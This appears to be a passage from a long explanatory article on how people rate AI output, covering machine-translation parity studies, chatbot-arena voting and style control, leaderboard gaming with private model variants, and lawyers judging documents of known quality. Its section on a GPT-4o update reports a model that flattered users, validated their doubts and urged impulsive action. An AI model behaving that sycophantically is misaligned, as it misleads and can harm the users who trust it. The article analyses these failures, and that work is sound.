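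The ordinary participants' near-chance score is even harder to interpret. Some may have found the five answers equally good. Others may have had clear preferences but not known how a philosopher writes, or may not have followed the arguments well enough to form a view. A reader who can't follow the arguments will rate sound and confused ones alike, as the crowd may have done with answers about reinforcement learning.

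Recognition would settle how people rate two sources only if readers could not tell them apart even after long practice with feedback on each attempt. Those readers could have no consistent preference either, because practice would have taught them to use it as a clue. The Dennett experts did not meet this condition, since they did much better than chance without any practice. Even if readers did meet it, that would only mean the texts seemed equally good to them. One text could still contain a mistake that none of those readers knew enough to notice.

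The simplest remedy is to ask raters about authorship and merit separately. *PersonaFactory* (2026) uses a model to rewrite requests in the style of invented users. Human raters guessed whether texts came from a person or a model and were right 55% of the time, which is compatible with chance. In a separate task, they rated how well the style matched, giving an average of 3.63 out of 5. A reader who saw only the guesses might have assumed the imitation was nearly perfect.

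## The claim that machine translation had matched human translators

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They published the translations and the ratings behind the claim. Two other teams then showed the same translations to new raters under different conditions, and both concluded that the human translations were better.

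### How Microsoft measured parity

The articles came from the 2017 test set of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where companies and universities compare their systems. Microsoft paid a vendor for a new human translation and told the translators not to use online translation tools. Bilingual crowd raters then saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced it. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers occasionally included a deliberately damaged translation and excluded raters who failed to notice.

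Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores, so the system met their definition.

The problem with this definition is that a small study can miss a real difference. The researchers also included a translation that people had made by correcting Google Translate's output. Microsoft's systems scored significantly higher than this translation in the first round of rating. They did not in the second round, which used the same sentences and almost the same raters, but the difference was significant again when the researchers pooled three rounds.

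The pooled comparison had at least 1,827 ratings for each translation. If the ratings are independent, a difference of about 0.065 standard deviations would be significant, and the human and machine translations differed by only 0.017. With 50 ratings each, a difference would have had to reach about 0.39 to be significant. The system from the Chinese company Sogou, which had done best at WMT in 2017, trailed the human translation by 0.31, so with that few ratings it would more often than not have reached parity too. Microsoft's result was therefore precise, and the doubts about it concern what the raters could see and what they were rating.

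The human standard was also loose. WMT's own human translation of the same articles scored 62.1, about 7 points below Microsoft's best system. Hassan and colleagues knew the WMT translation contained errors, and they warned that parity with one set of human translations does not necessarily extend to other languages or kinds of text.

### From sentences to whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, recruited professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. The translators saw Microsoft's translation beside the human translation and either picked the better one or called them equal. Four also saw the Chinese original and judged which version expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the two translations and judged which was better English. Both groups rated isolated sentences and whole articles, which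 averaged about eight sentences.

| Question | What raters saw | Chose human | Chose machine | Machine's share, counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | One sentence | 86 | 103 | 50% |
| Meaning | Whole article | 104 | 74 | 37% |
| Better English | One sentence | 106 | 66 | 32% |
| Better English | Whole article | 99 | 44 | 22% |

Professionals who judged the meaning of single sentences found no significant difference, as Microsoft's crowd had, so expertise alone did not overturn the result. For whole articles, the human translation's win rate, excluding ties, rose from 46% to 58%. A shift that large would happen by chance about once in 80 times if every judgement were independent, but several raters judged the same articles, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. On the quality of the English, the win rate rose from 62% to 69%, which could easily be chance.

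The result also depended on what raters were asked to judge. Microsoft had asked only about meaning, but when Läubli and colleagues asked about the fluency of the English, professionals preferred the human version even when they saw only single sentences. This surprised the researchers, since fluency was supposed to be a strength of machine translation. They suggest that the raters who judged meaning, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have favoured the machine translation because it followed the Chinese more literally.

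A rater who sees one sentence at a time can miss inconsistent translations of a name. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". If one sentence of such an article read "Drivers like WeChat Move" and a later one read "WeChat mobile is free", both would be good English, and a rater who saw only the first could take "WeChat Move" for a reasonable short form of the name. A reader of the whole article would think that the machine's three names referred to three different apps, one of them made by Twitter.

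Microsoft's system was prone to this mistake because it translated each sentence separately, while the human translators could read the whole article. Rating sentences in isolation hid the advantage this gave the humans.

### Articles that had already been translated

WMT had taken half of the test set from Chinese news and half from English news, and had people translate each half into the other language. For the English half, Microsoft's system was therefore translating a Chinese translation back into English. Translators tend to simplify, which makes their text easier to translate again. The Chinese originals had a more varied vocabulary, with a ratio of distinct words to total words 13% higher than in the translated half.

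Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, compared the two halves. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. They read the sentences in order and could see the ones before and after. TrueSkill, a rating system that turns comparisons into scores much as Elo does, gave these results:

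| Original language | Raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | All five | 1.59 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Chinese | All five | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| English | All five | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Chinese | Two professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese | Three researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings. The human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 among sentences from Chinese articles. This lead was of borderline statistical significance when they analysed all the ratings and significant when they analysed the Chinese articles alone. The lead disappeared among sentences from English articles. The tie Microsoft reported therefore depended partly on its mix of articles, even with the same raters judging the same isolated sentences.

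This is hard to reconcile with the other study, in which professionals also judged isolated sentences from Chinese articles and did not prefer the human version when comparing meaning. That study had far fewer judgements, and choosing the better translation is a different task from scoring each one separately.

Some of the machine's wins on the English half were deserved. One original headline described a loft in downtown Los Angeles (DTLA) that "gets a cozy makeover". The headline had been translated into Chinese, and the human translation back into English was "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Microsoft's was "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", and both professionals rightly preferred it. Toral and colleagues suspect that the human translations came from inexperienced translators, or from people correcting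 machine output. If so, the raters may have judged these sentences well, but matching such translations doesn't show that the machine matched a good professional.

### What professional translators notice

On the Chinese articles, the professionals saw a gap of 1.05 between the human translation and Microsoft's, while the researchers saw a gap of 0.38. The researchers made more comparisons, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why their gap was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.25 versus 0.13), though both figures are low. Two professionals are too few to represent the profession, but Toral and colleagues cite an earlier project in 11 languages in which crowd raters consistently scored machine translations higher than professionals did.

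Crowd raters may be rewarding a literal style. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), they favoured literal machine translations and marked down human ones that departed from a reference translation. A literal translation is easy to check because most words have an obvious counterpart. It takes more skill to recognise that a freer translation has the same meaning, so less experienced raters may mark a good one as inaccurate.

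### Marking errors instead of giving an overall verdict

Raters can also mark each mistake. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, a professional translator highlights the faulty words, names the type of error and calls it major or minor. A formula then turns the errors into a score, so the rater never gives an overall impression.

Suppose a rater deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. In the article about the parking app, the rater might mark "Twitter Move Car" as major and the two other wrong names as minor, for a total deduction of 7 points. A human version with one clumsy phrase would lose 1 point. Other people can look at the highlighted words and dispute the marks, which they can't do if the rater only says which version they prefer.

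In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in this way, with the whole document in view. The texts included human translations and the output of leading systems from WMT's 2020 evaluation. The translators' ranking differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowd raters. They clearly placed human translation ahead of machine translation, as trained readers had also done when they looked more closely at the Microsoft system's output.

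### The WMT results of 2025

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) names three things that can affect a verdict of parity: the choice of raters, the context they see and the quality of the human translations. WMT has since changed its practice on all three. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues describe an evaluation in which translation agencies supplied the human translations and raters worked with whole documents or long extracts. Every text was originally written in the source language, and the organisers chose difficult material for several kinds of text.

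Most raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA). They marked each error as major or minor, then gave the passage, usually about 100 words long, a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make the score depend less on a general impression. For two language pairs, translators rated with MQM, which gives negative scores because errors only subtract points. The table covers the 15 pairs with a human translation. "Top group" means no competitor was reliably better.

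| Translation | Raters | Human | Best system | Human in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | Translators | 87.5 | 77.6 | Yes |
| English to Estonian | Translators | 83.1 | 78.8 | Yes |
| English to Korean (MQM) | Translators | −1.9 | −2.5 | Yes |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | Translators | −3.5 | −4.4 | Yes |
| English to Japanese | Translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 | Yes |
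| English to Chinese | Translators or linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 | No |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Selected online workers | 78.5 | 77.0 | Yes |
| English to Russian | Selected online workers | 70.5 | 83.4 | No |
| English to Ukrainian | Selected online workers | 87.3 | 90.3 | No |
| English to Serbian | Selected online workers | 88.7 | 94.2 | No |
| English to Bhojpuri | Selected online workers | 92.6 | 94.9 | No |
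| English to Maasai | Selected online workers | 9.6 | 9.8 | No |
| English to Czech | Linguists, researchers and students | 84.5 | 88.7 | No |
| Czech to German | Linguists, researchers and students | 82.8 | 90.7 | No |
| Czech to Ukrainian | Linguists, researchers and students | 90.1 | 92.9 | No |

At least one system beat the human translation in 9 of the 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was best or tied for best among the systems in 14 of the 16 pairs that people rated. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the previous year's evaluation, the human translation was in the top group in 7 of 11 pairs. The languages and texts changed between the two years, so the comparison is only rough.

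Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence separately, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 95% of the 2025 material as whole documents. Showing raters more of the text therefore no longer exposes the same weakness.

The choice of raters may still matter. The human translation was in the top group for five of the six language pairs rated by translators, sometimes with linguists, and for one of the nine rated by others. This could reflect the raters' training, but the languages and the agencies that supplied the human translations also differed. Icelandic, for example, may be harder for machines. English to Chinese is the clearest exception to the pattern, since trained raters placed ten systems above the human translation.

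Some rankings also depend on very few annotators. Kocmi and colleagues list only one each for English to Czech and Czech to German, so one person's taste could have affected every score in those pairs. For Maasai, the scores near 10 mean that even the human translation was largely unusable, so beating it proves little.

Error marking is also limited because a translation can be free of mistakes and still be dull. A researcher with translation experience re-rated part of the Serbian material and also marked passages that read exceptionally naturally. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, about 3.5% in Gemini's and around 1% or less in several other systems'. The researcher thought the official ratings might have undervalued the human version. Gemini still had a higher score and fewer errors than the human translation, so its lead in Serbian does not seem to depend on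 leaving good style out of the ratings.

The same researcher found that official raters had missed some words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as wrong. Kocmi and colleagues add that agency translations are not always edited as much as published books or legal documents. The 2025 results are good evidence that the best systems now match or beat ordinary commissioned translation in many language pairs, but they don't show how those systems compare with the best human translation.

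WMT's next results are due at its conference in Budapest in November 2026. WMT (2026) plans a contrastive version of the rating, which follows the approach in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) and shows each rater several translations at once. But many language pairs will have no human translation to compare with the machine output. According to the instructions for a companion task at WMT (2026), the reference translations that do exist will be machine output corrected by people or selected by software. The new ratings may separate the systems more finely, but they will not show how the systems compare with a translator working from scratch.

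## Public votes between anonymous chatbots

Visitors to a public arena's website put their own questions to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer, whereas WMT's raters judge texts that the organisers chose. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Developers, journalists and researchers soon treated its ranking as the standard way to compare chatbots, which gave developers a strong reason to train their models to do well on it.

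### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, and two chatbots answer it side by side. The visitor chooses a winner or declares a tie without knowing which chatbots wrote the answers. The site then ranks the chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.

Arena voters have one advantage over hired raters: they know what they wanted from the answer. But they often ask about things they don't know, and nothing makes them check an answer before voting.

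The ranking also depends on who visits and what they ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, note that a published set of 33,000 arena conversations includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, with non-English prompts rising from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

A changing mix of questions is a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one fixed strength. Of the 243 public models in the audit by Singh and colleagues, 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes, so their scores reflected older questions. The researchers also simulated four models, one of which beat another 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on a second kind. When they withdrew one of the four just before the second kind became common, the final ranking changed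 completely.

### Adding style to the formula

If each model's score is the natural logarithm of its Bradley–Terry strength, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B, or log-odds, is the difference between the two scores. Style control adds the differences in presentation:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …

Here d₁ might be how much longer A's answer is than B's, and w₁ the weight of length in the votes. The site estimates the scores and weights together from the votes and ranks the models by their scores alone.

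Suppose model A's log-odds of beating model B are 0.2 lower because its answers are worse, but 0.5 higher because of its presentation. The log-odds of a win for A are then 0.3, and A wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) of the votes, or about 57%. With equal presentation, the log-odds are −0.2 and A wins about 45%. On the Elo scale, A leads by 52 points before adjusting for presentation and trails by 35 afterward.

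The calculation can separate a model's score from its style because the style of a model's answers varies. If model A wins 57% of votes against model B when its answers are much longer, but only 45% when both models' answers are equally long, the extra wins increase the weight for length rather than A's score.

### The first style-controlled ranking

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked close to the top of the arena, much higher than many people expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* offers two explanations, based on the model's contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet: GPT-4o-mini wrote in a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, and Claude refused a few too many requests.

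*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the arena, applied style control with four features: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The group divided the difference between two answers on each feature by their combined total, so 20 extra tokens is a large difference between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but almost none between answers of 500 and 520.

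Length had the largest weight, at 0.249 per standard deviation, enough to turn an even match into a 56% win rate. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length.

The table shows how the adjustment changed the ranking. Several models share a rank because their scores were too close to separate.

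| Model | All prompts, raw | All prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The top-ranked model stayed first, so style alone did not explain its rank. The two "mini" models dropped the most, which fits the suspicion that presentation had been making up for weaker content.

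Refusals complicate the adjustment. They are usually short, so when voters reject one, the calculation may attribute some of the loss to length and restore part of the model's score. Some of Claude's rise could have come from this, although a user who needed an answer would hardly call a refusal a matter of style.

LMSYS also warned that its analysis was observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write answers that are longer and more often correct, and the formula can't separate the effect of the length on votes from the effect of the reasoning.

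### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1417, just below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers discovered this was not the version Meta had released.

On 8 April, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Willison 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, changed its rules and added the released version to the arena. That version came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

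The experimental version of Maverick ranked about thirty places above the released version and gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. The answers may also have differed in accuracy or usefulness, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of style alone. It does show how far a developer can raise a model's rank by training a version for the voters. Anyone who chose Maverick for its advertised score would have downloaded the lower-ranked version.

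Arena's follow-up analysis, *Sentiment Control*, added emoji and tone to the style features. A Gemini model sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. A model that supplies the tone these users asked for is doing the task well, and adjusting scores for tone would remove some of the credit for that.

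### Choosing the best of many private scores

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models that Meta tested on the arena before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested between January and March 2025. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one developer that tested 27 variants before making one public, which ranked second. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they kept private.

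A developer who picks the best of several scores benefits from luck as well as quality. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the arena, and they tested this by secretly entering the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so two identical models would score 17 or more points apart by chance about a quarter of the time.

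LMArena made a similar point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, calling the gap ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can exploit that noise by submitting many entries. If a developer entered 27 identical copies of a model with the same margin of error, the top-scoring copy would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

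Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty variants in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

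New votes remove the luck from a variant's score, but not the effect of a taste that voters share. If a developer chooses the variant with the most appealing style, later voters will probably like that style too, and the score will stay high. LMArena considers it good that the arena helps developers find their best models, but the arena does this only if the variant that voters like best is also the best one.

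Private testing also gives a developer more of the arena's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. To measure the data's effect on performance, they trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the arena. The table shows each version's win rate against a Llama model on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to 500 difficult arena prompts, and its score on the MMLU exam questions.

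| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and the exam score fell slightly. LMArena replied that the experiment could not show what would happen on the arena, because no human had voted in it. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the exam results suggest that the training did not improve the model's general knowledge. It may have taught the model a style that the AI judge rated highly, or made it better at the kinds of tasks arena visitors set.

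Other parts of the dispute result from different definitions. LMArena rejected a claim that open models make up only 8.8% of the arena and put the share at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure includes only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models counted in *The Leaderboard Illusion* brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The charge of favouritism is harder to settle. LMArena pointed out that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. Another possible explanation is that academic labs had fewer variants to test.

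### What wins votes on a French arena

The most detailed public analysis of style in arena votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It covers 137,293 French-language votes in which the user chose a winner on Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in October 2024, and ranks the 116 models with at least 100 votes each. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

The researchers reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting and measured its formatting, length and language. To measure vocabulary variety, they took every 50-word stretch of the answer, including overlapping ones, divided the number of different words in each by 50, and averaged the results. Unlike a simple count of different words, this measure hardly depends on the answer's length.

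The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for each additional standard deviation of a feature, controlling for which models were competing. The first column gives results for each formatting feature separately, the next for all five together, and the last with length and language added, for the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

| Feature | By itself | With other formatting | With length and language |
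|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These associations are modest. Between two equally strong models, the answer with more bold text would win about 53% of the time (11% higher odds), and the one with more varied vocabulary about 54% (16.8% higher odds). Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more lists, headers and bold text. The votes can't show how much each of these features contributes by itself.

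Length mattered much more among short answers. In comparisons where the answers were shorter than usual, a standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% where they were longer than usual. One plausible reason is that very short answers often leave out something the user needed, so extra length adds more to them than to long answers.

The value of formatting also varied with the task. Code blocks, which set program code apart from ordinary text, were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the requests by keyword without checking the results, but they suggest that voters did not simply reward decoration, since a code block makes a program easier to copy but has no use in a letter.

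Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. About 11% of the votes came after the user had sent at least two messages. With all the features included, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after one message, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. The figure for vocabulary variety changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text helps readers find the main points when they have little else to judge by. A user who has asked follow-up questions has also seen how well each model handles corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits from those who stop. The researchers found much the same drop after allowing the effect of formatting to vary by topic, so differences in topic probably don't explain it, though other differences between the two groups still could.

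### Checking the adjusted rankings against benchmarks

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The changes can be larger on Compar:IA's own website, which applies style control by default. When Zilinskas and colleagues checked the site on 27 July 2026, style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and the French model Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. LMArena's public data from the same month also include raw and style-controlled rankings.

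Many people would find GPT-5.3 more believable in first place than in 47th, but they would be judging by other tests and its reputation. Some other placings look odd even after style control. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro with or without it, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scores much higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

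If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with capability tests that don't depend on votes. The researchers compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with the Epoch index and six individual benchmarks of science, mathematics, reasoning and programming. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
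|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The adjusted rankings did not agree better with the benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation in all seven rows, and adjusting for everything lowered it in six. None of the changes is statistically significant, though adjusting for everything came close on the Epoch index, with a change of −0.081 and an uncertainty range from −0.199 to +0.005. The agreement between rows is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many models appear in several rows.

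Neither GPT-5.3 nor that version of Mistral Medium had a matching entry in the Epoch index, so the comparison does not cover the largest changes on the website. The benchmarks also measure something narrower than arena votes do. A model that is poor at research mathematics can still be the best choice for someone who wants a recipe or a polite email.

### Bias or a sign of quality

These results may mean that presentation sways voters whatever the answer contains, in which case style control removes a bias. Alternatively, better models may organise and explain their answers better, and style control would then remove a real sign of quality.

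The earlier example of a model that gains 0.5 from presentation shows why votes can't decide between them. The model would get the same 57% of votes whether the 0.5 came from padding and needless bold text or from worked steps that make its answers longer and easier to check. In the first case, the model is worse than its rival, and its adjusted win rate of 45% is the right one. In the second, the users who preferred it were right.

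There is evidence for each reading. Crowd raters in Wu and Aji's experiment preferred long answers with serious errors to short, correct ones, which is plainly a bias. But Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn. Zilinskas and colleagues also found that models with higher raw ratings tend to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. This correlation fits both readings, because the ratings come from the same votes.

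Both readings may also be true, but of different models. If a developer has not trained a model to please arena voters, good formatting may come with generally careful training and be a fair clue to quality. Formatting is a much poorer clue when the developer has trained the model to please those voters, as Meta did with the experimental Maverick. An adjustment that treats all models alike will then overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

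Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on its presentation. They also recommend experiments that randomly vary an answer's formatting while keeping its content the same. Such experiments could settle whether formatting itself changes people's preferences, which arena votes can't. A study of legal documents settled a similar question by reversing the difference in length.

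### The flattering GPT-4o update

Developers also use votes and ratings to train their models, so a preference for a pleasing style can shape how those models respond. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

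OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Training on users' approval can increase that approval without making answers more correct. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

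Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. The company's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers at OpenAI who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its change in tone and style, and nobody in this testing explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the figures from users over these impressions and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". Within two days of the launch it was clear that something was wrong, and the company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

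A user who gives a thumbs-up records how an answer feels at that moment. A user may enjoy ChatGPT's encouragement to send an angry message and regret sending it a day later, but the rating stays positive. Each flattering answer could seem reasonable by itself, so the users in the test were not necessarily careless. The testers had an advantage because they talked to the model at length and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

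OpenAI has since promised to hold back updates if there are problems with the model's behaviour, even when users' ratings look good. The promise makes sense after a failure that testers had partly noticed, but their vague unease is easier to trust in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this episode can't show how reliable such doubts usually are.

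## Lawyers comparing documents of known quality

An experiment can separate length from quality more directly than arena votes can, by creating a known difference in quality and then changing the length. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues at Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey had one AI model write legal documents at three levels of quality. They then asked practising lawyers to judge the documents. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9% of comparisons. When the researchers later made the lower-quality document longer than the higher-quality one, the lawyers chose it more often than not.

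### Three levels of quality from one model

The 30 tasks came from a collection that former lawyers at large firms had written for Harvey. Sixteen concern business transactions and fourteen litigation. One is to rewrite an indemnification clause (which determines who pays for certain losses) to favour the client more, and another is to write questions to ask a defendant at a first interview.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every document, so the lawyers could not tell the documents apart by recognising their authors. Its instructions listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and careful handling of ambiguity. They set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and gave the same formatting rules each time. The model wrote 50 versions of each task at each level so that the results wouldn't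 depend on a few unusual drafts.

The 51 lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level. In about half of the tasks, the lawyer chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. In the others, the lawyer scored each document against Harvey's checklist for that task, which had 2 to 26 items. The checklists award points for things like required content and deduct them for faults such as invented facts. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

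| Result | Comparing pairs | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate", all lawyers pooled | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good", all lawyers pooled | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate", all lawyers pooled | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

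Equal checklist scores count as half a win in the 54.2% figure. Comparing pairs recovered the intended order more often and took less than half the time.

The pooled figures for comparisons are much higher than 66.9% because disagreements between individual lawyers average out. An average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels in each task. If each lawyer independently prefers the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of the 17 will prefer it about 93% of the time. Pooling would also strengthen a shared preference for longer documents.

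### Why the checklists found so little difference

Most checklist items did not distinguish between the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate documents item by item, the two received the same points 75.4% of the time. The excellent document received more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Ignoring the deductions barely changed the ranking.

The checklist items may have been too coarse. If a memo only has to mention a filing deadline to earn a point, a passing mention and a careful explanation may score the same. Or the documents may have differed little in what the lawyers who wrote the checklists considered necessary content. In that case the checklists were right, and the lawyers who compared pairs were responding to something else.

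Checklists still share one advantage with marked errors in translation, since they show other lawyers why a document lost points.

### Making the weaker document longer

An excellent document was typically twice as long as an intermediate one, and the longer document was the higher-level one in 99.3% of pairs. A program that always chose the document with more words would have beaten the lawyers easily. It would also have beaten the best of the study's eight AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8, which chose the higher-level document 89.0% of the time.

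To separate length from the intended quality, the researchers kept each excellent document and had the model write a new, longer version of its lower-level rival. They set the new length with a simple formula:

new length = 2 × length of excellent document − old length of rival

If the excellent document had 2,000 words and its rival had 1,000, the rival's new version would have about 3,000, making it longer by the same 1,000 words. The model received the same quality instructions as before, plus the target length. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these rebuilt pairs, all of which they had already judged in their original form. The table shows how often they chose the excellent document.

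| Rival document | Pairs | Excellent document longer | Excellent document shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
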